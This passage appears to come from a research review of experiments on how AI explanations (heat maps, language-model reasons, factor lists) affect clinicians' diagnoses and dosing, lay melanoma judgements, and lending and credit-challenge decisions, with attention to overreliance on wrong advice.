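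Another team compared two kinds of explanation in 2022, but had no group that saw the advice alone. They asked 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, which is a local explanation because it concerns one case. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. The researchers called this a global explanation because it conveys how the AI works in general. The advice was wrong for two of the eight X-rays.

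When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those shown typical X-rays 85.3%. The boxes made a large difference for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians shown boxes identified, compared with 46% of those shown typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays. This difference could easily be due to chance, as few cases had wrong advice.

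Physicians who saw boxes also moved to the AI's answer more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as relying on the AI without checking its answer. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only if it was high. The researchers suggested that confident advice with a precise box especially swayed non-radiologists.

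Radiologists on the research team drew these boxes by hand, so the experiment measured the effect of accurately placed boxes. Real heat maps are less reliable, and those Chapagai and colleagues tested often missed the disease.

### Advice on drug doses

Decisions about treatment are harder to study because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how far advice moved doctors' decisions. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

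Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with a list of five factors. The table shows how much the average dose differed from the average with patient data alone, counting increases and decreases equally.

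| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with five factors | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect with or without the factors, but other doctors' doses did not. Adding the factors did not make the advice more influential. Doctors' responses varied widely, with standard deviations between 60 and 86 ml per hour for fluid.

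The factors did little to help doctors judge a dose. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a dose for each. The list showed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from it why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose was right for the group. Several doctors said the factors did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also consider that the AI's doses alone may have already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

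The result does not rule out a benefit, because the average influence could have stayed the same if the factors had led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely. Detecting that would require knowing which recommendations were good. An earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, included deliberately poor recommendations, and explanations did not protect clinicians from them.

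### Why the results differ

The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

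This count gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial, and some of the six studies without an effect may have been too small to detect one. Jackson and colleagues also counted anything described in a study as explaining or clarifying the AI's advice. The count therefore does not measure the size of a typical effect, but it does make it hard to argue that adding an explanation will reliably improve decisions.

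These experiments suggest that explanations help most when they point to something about the patient that the clinician can check. A radiologist can return to a marked area of a chest X-ray and look for a lesion or a broken rib. The neurosurgeons could already see the tumour, so a map of the areas the model had used gave them little information about the tumour's grade. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians had to ask why a model would use bones to diagnose pneumonia, which is a question about the model rather than the patient. None of these experiments varied only whether the explanation could be checked against the patient, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

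Giving clinicians more information does not necessarily help. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence. Neither trust nor accuracy rose consistently as the explanations became fuller. However, everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

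Clinical expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed it less often than non-experts did. But knowing how to read an X-ray does not teach a clinician how to read a heat map of a model's behaviour, and in another study the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

Whether explanations help also depends on how often the model is wrong. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations made clinicians accept correct advice more often, and three in which explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong.

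In the lung-lesion experiment, the AI was right on about 90% of the X-rays. At that accuracy, heat maps would lead radiologists to follow correct advice about 87 more times per 1,000 X-rays and wrong advice about 7 more times. If radiologists behaved the same way with a worse model, heat maps would reduce the number of correct answers only when the model was right less than about 42% of the time.

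That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. At 90% accuracy, the heat maps would do more harm than good if each extra error was about 13 times as harmful as each error avoided. A missed cancer might well be that much worse than an unnecessary scan. The radiologists in this experiment found the same share of lesions with and without heat maps, but the result could differ with a model that missed more lesions.

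### What clinicians prefer and what helps them

Clinicians often say they want explanations, and researchers have asked which kinds they like best. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants saw five synthetic patients, each with three explanations of the prediction, which were a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions that were enough to produce it.

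All three kinds of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and feature attributions did so most. Nearly half the participants preferred to see several kinds together. Brown and colleagues advise developers to prioritize feature attributions but also allow for the other kinds.

They also asked participants to rank the factors that showed a patient was at high risk, before and after each explanation. Feature attributions changed these rankings most, perhaps partly because a feature attribution is itself a list of important factors that participants could easily copy. The model classified all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that clinicians would agree. The survey therefore could not show whether any explanation would help a nurse notice a false alarm.

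*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong predictions. Ten doctors at an Italian hospital each reviewed the cases of ten real patients with COVID-19, for whom a model had predicted either admission or care at home. The doctors preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation because it was simple. They agreed with 86% of the model's predictions, although half were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even assuming they accepted all the correct ones.

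A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may themselves have been mistaken. The doctors in the experiment saw the correct predictions first, which may have built up their trust. The experiment shows that doctors can be satisfied with an explanation of a prediction they should probably have questioned, but it does not show that explanations caused the high agreement, because every participant saw them.

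Other experiments compared ratings with behaviour. The intensive-care doctors rated the lists of factors at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between a doctor's rating and how closely they followed the explained advice. The 220 physicians rated boxes and typical X-rays as similarly useful, even though diagnoses were noticeably better with boxes when the advice was correct. A hospital that chose between products by surveying its staff could therefore miss a difference in performance.

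Trust is no better as a measure. Jackson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of clinicians' attitudes. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four, reduced them in three and made no difference in three. Some of the reductions were appropriate because the AI's advice was wrong.

Clinicians also differ in how often they want an explanation. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons before each heat map whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans, and seven said yes for more than 70%. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a heat map when the model disagreed with them. Software could be designed to show explanations only on request, but a doctor who agreed with a wrong prediction would then be less likely to look at the evidence against it.

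### How far the results apply to hospitals

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Most of the others were surveys or laboratory simulations, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice. In the experiments described above, clinicians worked on past or synthetic cases, so their answers affected no patient's treatment and the researchers could not measure effects on health. The intensive-care doctors could not watch a patient respond to a dose and adjust it, as they would on a ward. In the lung-lesion experiment, radiologists spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, and lesions were more common than in ordinary practice.

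The participants were not always typical either. Three-quarters of the 220 physicians were residents, doctors still in specialist training. Several teams recruited whoever was available through their own networks. Jin and colleagues contacted 236 eligible doctors, but only 35 took part.

An experiment with hundreds of clinicians may still include few AI errors. The neurosurgeons saw three misgraded scans, the radiologists saw five misclassified X-rays, and each of the 220 physicians received wrong advice twice. More participants would make the results for those errors more precise but would not show how clinicians respond to other kinds of error. The sessions were also too short for clinicians to learn from experience when a model tends to fail.

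Most participants had little at stake. The neurosurgeons answered an anonymous survey, and the radiologists in the lung-lesion experiment received the same pay however well they did. Radiologists who have to sign a report might examine a heat map more carefully. They might also follow the software more readily if they expect to be blamed for overruling it when it is right. The experiments assessed diagnoses, doses and opinions, but did not test how well a clinician could later use the explanation to justify a decision to a patient or an investigator.

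## Experiments with clinicians shown written reasons from language models

The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours complained that heat maps showed a place on the scan but not what the model had found there. Written reasons can supply that information. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, and cited the long blindness as a sign that the disease began there. A doctor can check these facts in the record and judge whether they support the diagnosis.

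The same facts can also support a wrong answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for five possible diagnoses of this patient, it ranked metastatic carcinoma first, cited the same liver masses as evidence, and left melanoma off the list. Either explanation could convince a hurried reader, and neither necessarily describes how the model reached its answer.

### Radiologists given a diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasons

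Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

The table shows how much each kind of advice changed radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working alone, and how often they gave the same diagnosis as the model. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the model's figures refer to the first diagnosis.

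| Advice | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

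Radiologists shown step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those shown only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Both groups followed wrong advice about equally often (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasons helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasons may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when the researchers asked it to explain step by step, and on 15 when they asked only for a diagnosis. Radiologists followed about nine in ten correct suggestions, so the extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were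 right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, not a significant difference. They note that this also removed the cases where the advice mattered most.

Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in the list format, compared with five for the plain diagnosis and four for the step-by-step format, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. A radiologist who rejected wrong advice could also have given a different wrong diagnosis.

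Participants rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy.

### Reasons for another model's answer

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had one model classify photographs of skin and asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to justify the classification in a few bullet points. They gave GPT-4V the first model's answer, whether right or wrong, but not the calculations behind it. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

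In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, ten of which the AI classified correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's prediction with either only a confidence score, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's reasons. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from recognising harmless moles, and participants did not become significantly better at recognising melanoma.

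| What lay participants saw | Change when AI was right (percentage points) | Change when AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the confidence score, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation counts a missed melanoma as no worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor. The extra harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between kinds of explanation were not.

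Lay people seem to have found GPT-4V's explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office. The closest result in the 2025 version of the paper is about the quality of explanations, each of which three dermatologists rated for correctness and informativeness. When the prediction was correct but the explanation was rated low, written reasons helped lay people about 12 points more than heat maps did and 9 points more than similar images did.

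When the first model was wrong, GPT-4V tended to cite standard warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see, and it rarely invented signs. In one case the first model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That could be true of the mole, but a lay person would not know that it was weak evidence of melanoma.

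The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction and confidence score and by 17.7 with written reasons, but the gap between these gains could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Written reasons did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

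Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some gave their own diagnosis first. Others saw the advice first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians who saw written reasons, it increased the share by 19 points.

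Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but final accuracy was equal, so the evidence for this rule is weak. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards.

### True statements in support of wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguished whether the AI's advice was correct from whether its explanation was correct. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heat map for 20, a written reason for 20 and both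 for 20.

A small model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, but not whether it reflected how the AI reached its decision.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Written reasons that were more correct did particular harm, making participants about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than they were with no explanation.

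An AI's written reason can correctly describe a shadow at the base of the lung even when the AI has named the wrong disease, because several diseases can cause that shadow. A doctor who looks for the shadow will find it and may feel reassured. The heat-map experiments suggested that explanations help most when clinicians can check them against the patient. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that doctors also need to ask what else could have caused the cited finding.

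Heat maps could also mislead, lowering accuracy by 4.9 points when a better explanation accompanied wrong advice or a worse one accompanied right advice. When the explanation's quality matched the advice's, heat maps and written explanations together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. Over all 80 X-rays these effects cancelled out, and the four conditions did not differ significantly.

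Participants liked the written reasons best. Nearly four in five ranked them first or second of the four conditions, while heat maps had the worst average rank. Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate.

### Comparison images instead of reasons

Another approach is to give doctors material for checking a diagnosis and leave the reasoning to them. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed doctors the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays in which other physicians had confirmed that condition. The doctors could compare the patient's X-ray with these and decide whether it looked the same.

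They tested this on 69 American physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of support.

| Support | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report that comparison images gave the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure matches only the cases where the AI was right. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays, so overall accuracy works out to about 55% with comparison images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so a 3-point difference is little evidence that the images helped. Checking should matter most when the AI is wrong, and in those cases comparison images did no better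 than the diagnosis alone.

Comparison images may have helped doctors who were unsure. About 30% of low-confidence answers were right when doctors saw comparison images, compared with 15% when they saw the diagnosis alone and 10% when they saw heat maps. These percentages are based on few answers, because each doctor saw only three X-rays with each kind of support.

Nobody in this experiment saw written reasons, but Xu and colleagues compared them with similar images. When the AI was wrong, similar images reduced their lay participants' accuracy less than written reasons did, but they also improved it less when the AI was right.

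### Displayed reasoning and deference

Many newer language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their makers often show users these steps or a summary. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this display encourages people to hand over their judgement, but they ran no experiment of their own.

In their account, a phrase such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" makes the software seem to think. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do. Seeming to think is not enough, since few people would ask a randomly chosen person to calculate a drug dose. If this account is right, displayed reasoning should have the largest effect on readers who already consider the AI superior. An experiment could test this by measuring that belief first, but none of those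 described here did.

Lack and colleagues' paper takes its clinical evidence from other researchers, including Xu and colleagues' experiments, so it does not independently confirm those experiments. It also describes an earlier study in which many participants failed to notice that two explanations contradicted each other. When an explanation conflicted with medical knowledge, some participants assumed the model knew something they did not.

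Lack and colleagues want developers to stop presenting such text as an explanation, and user training to warn against asking for it. They compare AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe based on trial evidence even when nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. They add that even a perfectly faithful account of a wrong answer might not lead anyone to reject the answer.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasons did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice, but the radiologists who saw them were the most accurate group. A hospital that removed the reasons might lose some of that accuracy, unless the gain came entirely from the model's better answers.

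### Are experts protected?

Reports of Xu and colleagues' study emphasised that doctors resisted wrong advice. Zewe writes that clinicians "were not tripped up" by it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, is more cautious and describes an effect that fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

If the physicians were right 11.5% of the time on their own, even following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 percentage points. The next table compares groups who saw wrong advice without a heat map or written reasons, including the hospital clinicians and neurosurgeons from the heat-map experiments.

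| Participants and task | Accuracy without AI | Change with wrong advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, causes of respiratory failure | 73% | −11 |
| Lay people, melanoma or mole | 70% | −15 |
| Neurosurgeons, brain tumour grade | 56% | −9 |
| Physicians, chest X-rays | 24% | +3 |
| Primary care physicians, skin disease | 11.5% | No more than 2 |

The starting figures for the neurosurgeons and chest X-ray physicians cover only cases where the AI was wrong, while the others cover all cases. Even so, wrong advice clearly worsened performance in the three groups that started above 50%, but not in the two that started below 25%. The harm tracks how far performance could fall more closely than it tracks expertise. A better test would count how often doctors adopted the AI's particular mistake. Spitzer and colleagues counted this and found that experienced radiologists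 adopted the mistake in at least a quarter of cases, and in most cases when it came first in a list.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their lay and physician tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is their best evidence that experience protects against deference, but their definition of deference can also capture lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong, and could then be classed as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology than the physicians would be classed as deferential more often even if they relied on the AI no more.

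Experiments with skin specialists have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested an AI that named the features dermatologists look for and marked them on the image. The explanations increased 116 clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not improve their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), an eye-tracking study of the same approach, found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The size of the improvement was unrelated to their experience. Both studies concern the benefit of explanations in general, so they don't show whether specialists resist a persuasive reason for a wrong diagnosis.

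### Older models and newer ones

Both GPT-4 experiments used versions from early 2024. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment took part in late 2025, when that version was already old. As of December 2026, it is several generations behind. Kayser and colleagues and Solomon and colleagues used small specialised models. The AI accuracy figures from all four experiments are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of systems a hospital could buy now.

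A more accurate model changes the balance between the benefits and harms of persuasion. If lay people responded as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment but the AI were right 95% of the time, written reasons would raise average accuracy by about 4 percentage points over a plain prediction, compared with about 3 points when the AI is right 83% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think that even the ranked list might suit a more accurate model. They also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in their experiment, so a radiologist who overrode it often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

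The remaining errors may be harder to notice, however. Newer models are less likely to give obviously bad reasons, and Kayser and colleagues found that the better reasons led doctors to accept wrong advice. Doctors may also see less of the model's text. Lack and colleagues note that some products hide the intermediate steps or have a smaller model summarise them, which adds another step where the explanation can differ from the calculation. None of these experiments tested such summaries on clinicians.

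## Experiments on explanations in lending decisions

In most of the experiments with clinicians, the explanation appeared whether or not the clinician wanted it. Lending software can instead show a risk score and display the explanation only if the user clicks a button. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied who chooses to see the explanation and whether that choice depends on what they stand to earn.

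### Choosing not to look

Chan's participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Under the plan Chan registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could accept the AI's recommendation and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The $10,000 loans were real, but the lender acted on a participant's decision only if Chan drew it at random.

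Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, which aligned their incentives with the lender's. These amounts come from Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study.

The plan included three versions of the explanation. The shortest described only in general terms how the model worked. A longer one added SHAP results for the borrower's finances, and the longest also included race and gender.

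When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override it, a relative increase of 40.6%. These figures imply that overrides rose from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters of participants still followed the AI. The effect stayed the same when Chan controlled for participants' own repayment forecasts, so participants seem to have objected to the basis for the recommendation rather than doubted its accuracy.

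But when participants could choose what to see, about 80% looked at the risk scores and only about 45% looked at the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the scores, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. That last difference was about 10 points when Chan told participants that the explanation might involve race and gender.

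The gap nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether their phone number was odd or even. It also faded when he described the explanation as purely financial. Participants with money at stake were therefore avoiding information about discrimination in particular, which is why Chan calls their behaviour wilful ignorance. If they learned that the AI penalised women, they would have to choose between their bonus and their sense of fairness, and not looking let them follow the AI without facing that choice.

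Wilful ignorance cannot account for most of the skipping. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the share who did so differed by only about 9 percentage points between the two kinds of pay. Others may have skipped it because they were in a hurry or not curious.

An explanation can make a loan officer responsible for what it reveals, because someone who has read that the model penalises women can no longer claim not to have known. Chan also let participants reduce the bonus of someone else who had accepted a biased recommendation, paying one cent for each dollar they took away. On average, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people paid for repayment. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered, so participants blamed them for avoiding the information, although avoiding it may have made the decision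 easier at the time.

Optional explanations could therefore go unread in the cases where a bank most needs someone to read them. Altiorem mentions mandates and auditor access as possible remedies. Auditors who saw the explanations could detect a biased model even if loan officers had not looked at them. A bank could also record whether officers open the explanations, though they can do so without reading them.

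Real lenders will seldom see bias as plainly as Chan's participants did, because American law forbids them to count race or sex against a borrower. A model can still disadvantage women through another input that correlates with sex. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment on predicting late repayment, using synthetic data that linked the borrower's university to gender. The researchers tested telling participants about the link. An officer who sees only "university" in a list of factors may not realise that it stands in for gender. Chan's 7.4 points may therefore overstate how often ordinary explanations would prompt an officer to object.

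### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Loan officers sometimes have information that the model lacks, such as that an applicant has just found a better job. An explanation can show the officer whether that information should change the decision, and Chan ran another experiment to test whether people recognise this.

Participants had to guess whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. They then learned from a private note that the applicant's two-year gap in employment had been for an accredited training programme. In the model's training data, such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job. Participants then bid again for the explanation.

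The note makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose, for example, that 30% of applicants with a high-risk label repay, whatever the main factor. Without the note, the best guess is that an applicant will default, which is right 70% of the time, and no explanation would change that guess.

Now suppose the employment gap is the main factor behind half of these labels. An applicant who spent the gap in training repays 80% of the time if the gap was the main factor, and 30% of the time if something else was. A participant who sees the note but no explanation does best by always guessing repayment, which is right 55% of the time. A participant who also sees the explanation can guess repayment when it shows the gap as the main factor and default otherwise, which is right 75% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points.

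Participants nevertheless bid 25.6% less after reading the note, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough about the applicant. In a group that received a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together, bids rose by 23.7%.

Under Chan's registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), everyone bid without the note before bidding with it, so some of the fall could reflect waning interest. Waning interest would not explain why bids rose after the tutorial, since the group that took it bid in the same order. But a tutorial about the value of explanations might have prompted people to bid more without fully following the logic. In either case, if a bank asked its loan officers how much they valued explanations, they could report a low value even where explanations would improve their decisions.

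### Finding mistakes in credit decisions

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested whether explanations help people spot a wrong decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them, as consumers, to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant read five decisions a lender had made with an algorithm's help, accepted or challenged each one, and earned money for every correct answer.

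Two of the decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal. The other three were mistaken refusals:

- In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- In another, the algorithm looked only at a debt collection account and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

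Participants could confirm only the data error by comparing the explanation with the profile. For the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The full list showed every item of data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not show which items mattered. The factor list showed only the items the algorithm had used, with how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined version added averages and sources to the factor list. The fullest version also included the decision rule, such as "accept if there are no recent debt collections or late payments".

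The table gives the results for the full list and the change, in percentage points, with each of the other explanations.

| Outcome | Full list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the data error | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
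| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the full list were slightly worse at finding wrong data and much better at finding faulty logic. They accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups did, so they were not simply more willing to challenge everything.

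Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong entry is easier to notice in a shorter table. For faulty logic, they suggest that explaining how the algorithm decided leads people to check whether it followed its own rule and to stop asking whether the rule is sensible. The results of adding the rule to the combined explanation support this. The share who challenged reliance on one factor fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the failure to consider relevant facts fell from 36% to 31%.

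A simpler possibility is that the full list drew more attention to income. All participants could see the applicant's income in the profile, but the full list repeated it beside the average for past applicants. That average is £43,166 in the messages reproduced in *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), so an income of £280,000 stands out. The factor list left income out when the algorithm had not used it, so participants had to notice the omission themselves.

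Assuming the two kinds of faulty logic are equally common, people would catch more mistakes with the factor list than with the full list only if over 80% of mistakes were data errors. American adverse action notices resemble the factor list, so they may help people correct wrong information but do little to help them question the model's logic.

The experiment also shows why understanding and good judgement need separate tests. When asked which factor mattered most, 67% of people with the full list answered correctly, and the other groups did 16 to 18 percentage points better. Yet those groups were worse at judging the algorithm's decisions, even though they felt more confident and were 12 to 16 points more likely to say that they had enough information. FCA rules require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers, and a satisfaction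 survey would be a poor way to do this, as it would be with clinicians.

Participants also answered a question about the algorithm's role. Every message said that the tool helped credit card officers find risky applications and did not decide on its own. Only 46% of people with the full list chose the answer that matched this, and the share was 12 percentage points lower when people also saw the decision rule. A customer who thinks the algorithm made the decision may not realise there is an officer to hold responsible.

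Some of the "wrong" answers were defensible. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as mistaken if they predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments, but they acknowledge that lenders consider other factors too. A cautious lender might refuse someone with a recent debt collection regardless of income. Each type of mistake also appeared only once, and every group received an explanation, so the results do not show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

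The evidence about professionals is indirect. Loan officers know more about credit than most consumers, so they might notice at once that a rule ignores income. But they also see many more cases, and could come to trust a rule that is usually right. The experiment gives a bank good reason to test its explanations on its own staff, using both kinds of mistake, but the bank cannot predict the result from the experiment.

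The pilot study *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measured overreliance in lending decisions more directly, also with participants who were not required to have lending expertise. They followed 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations without an explanation and 62.5% with a feature-based one, so listing the factors made almost no difference. They followed 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome.

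### Effects on later decisions

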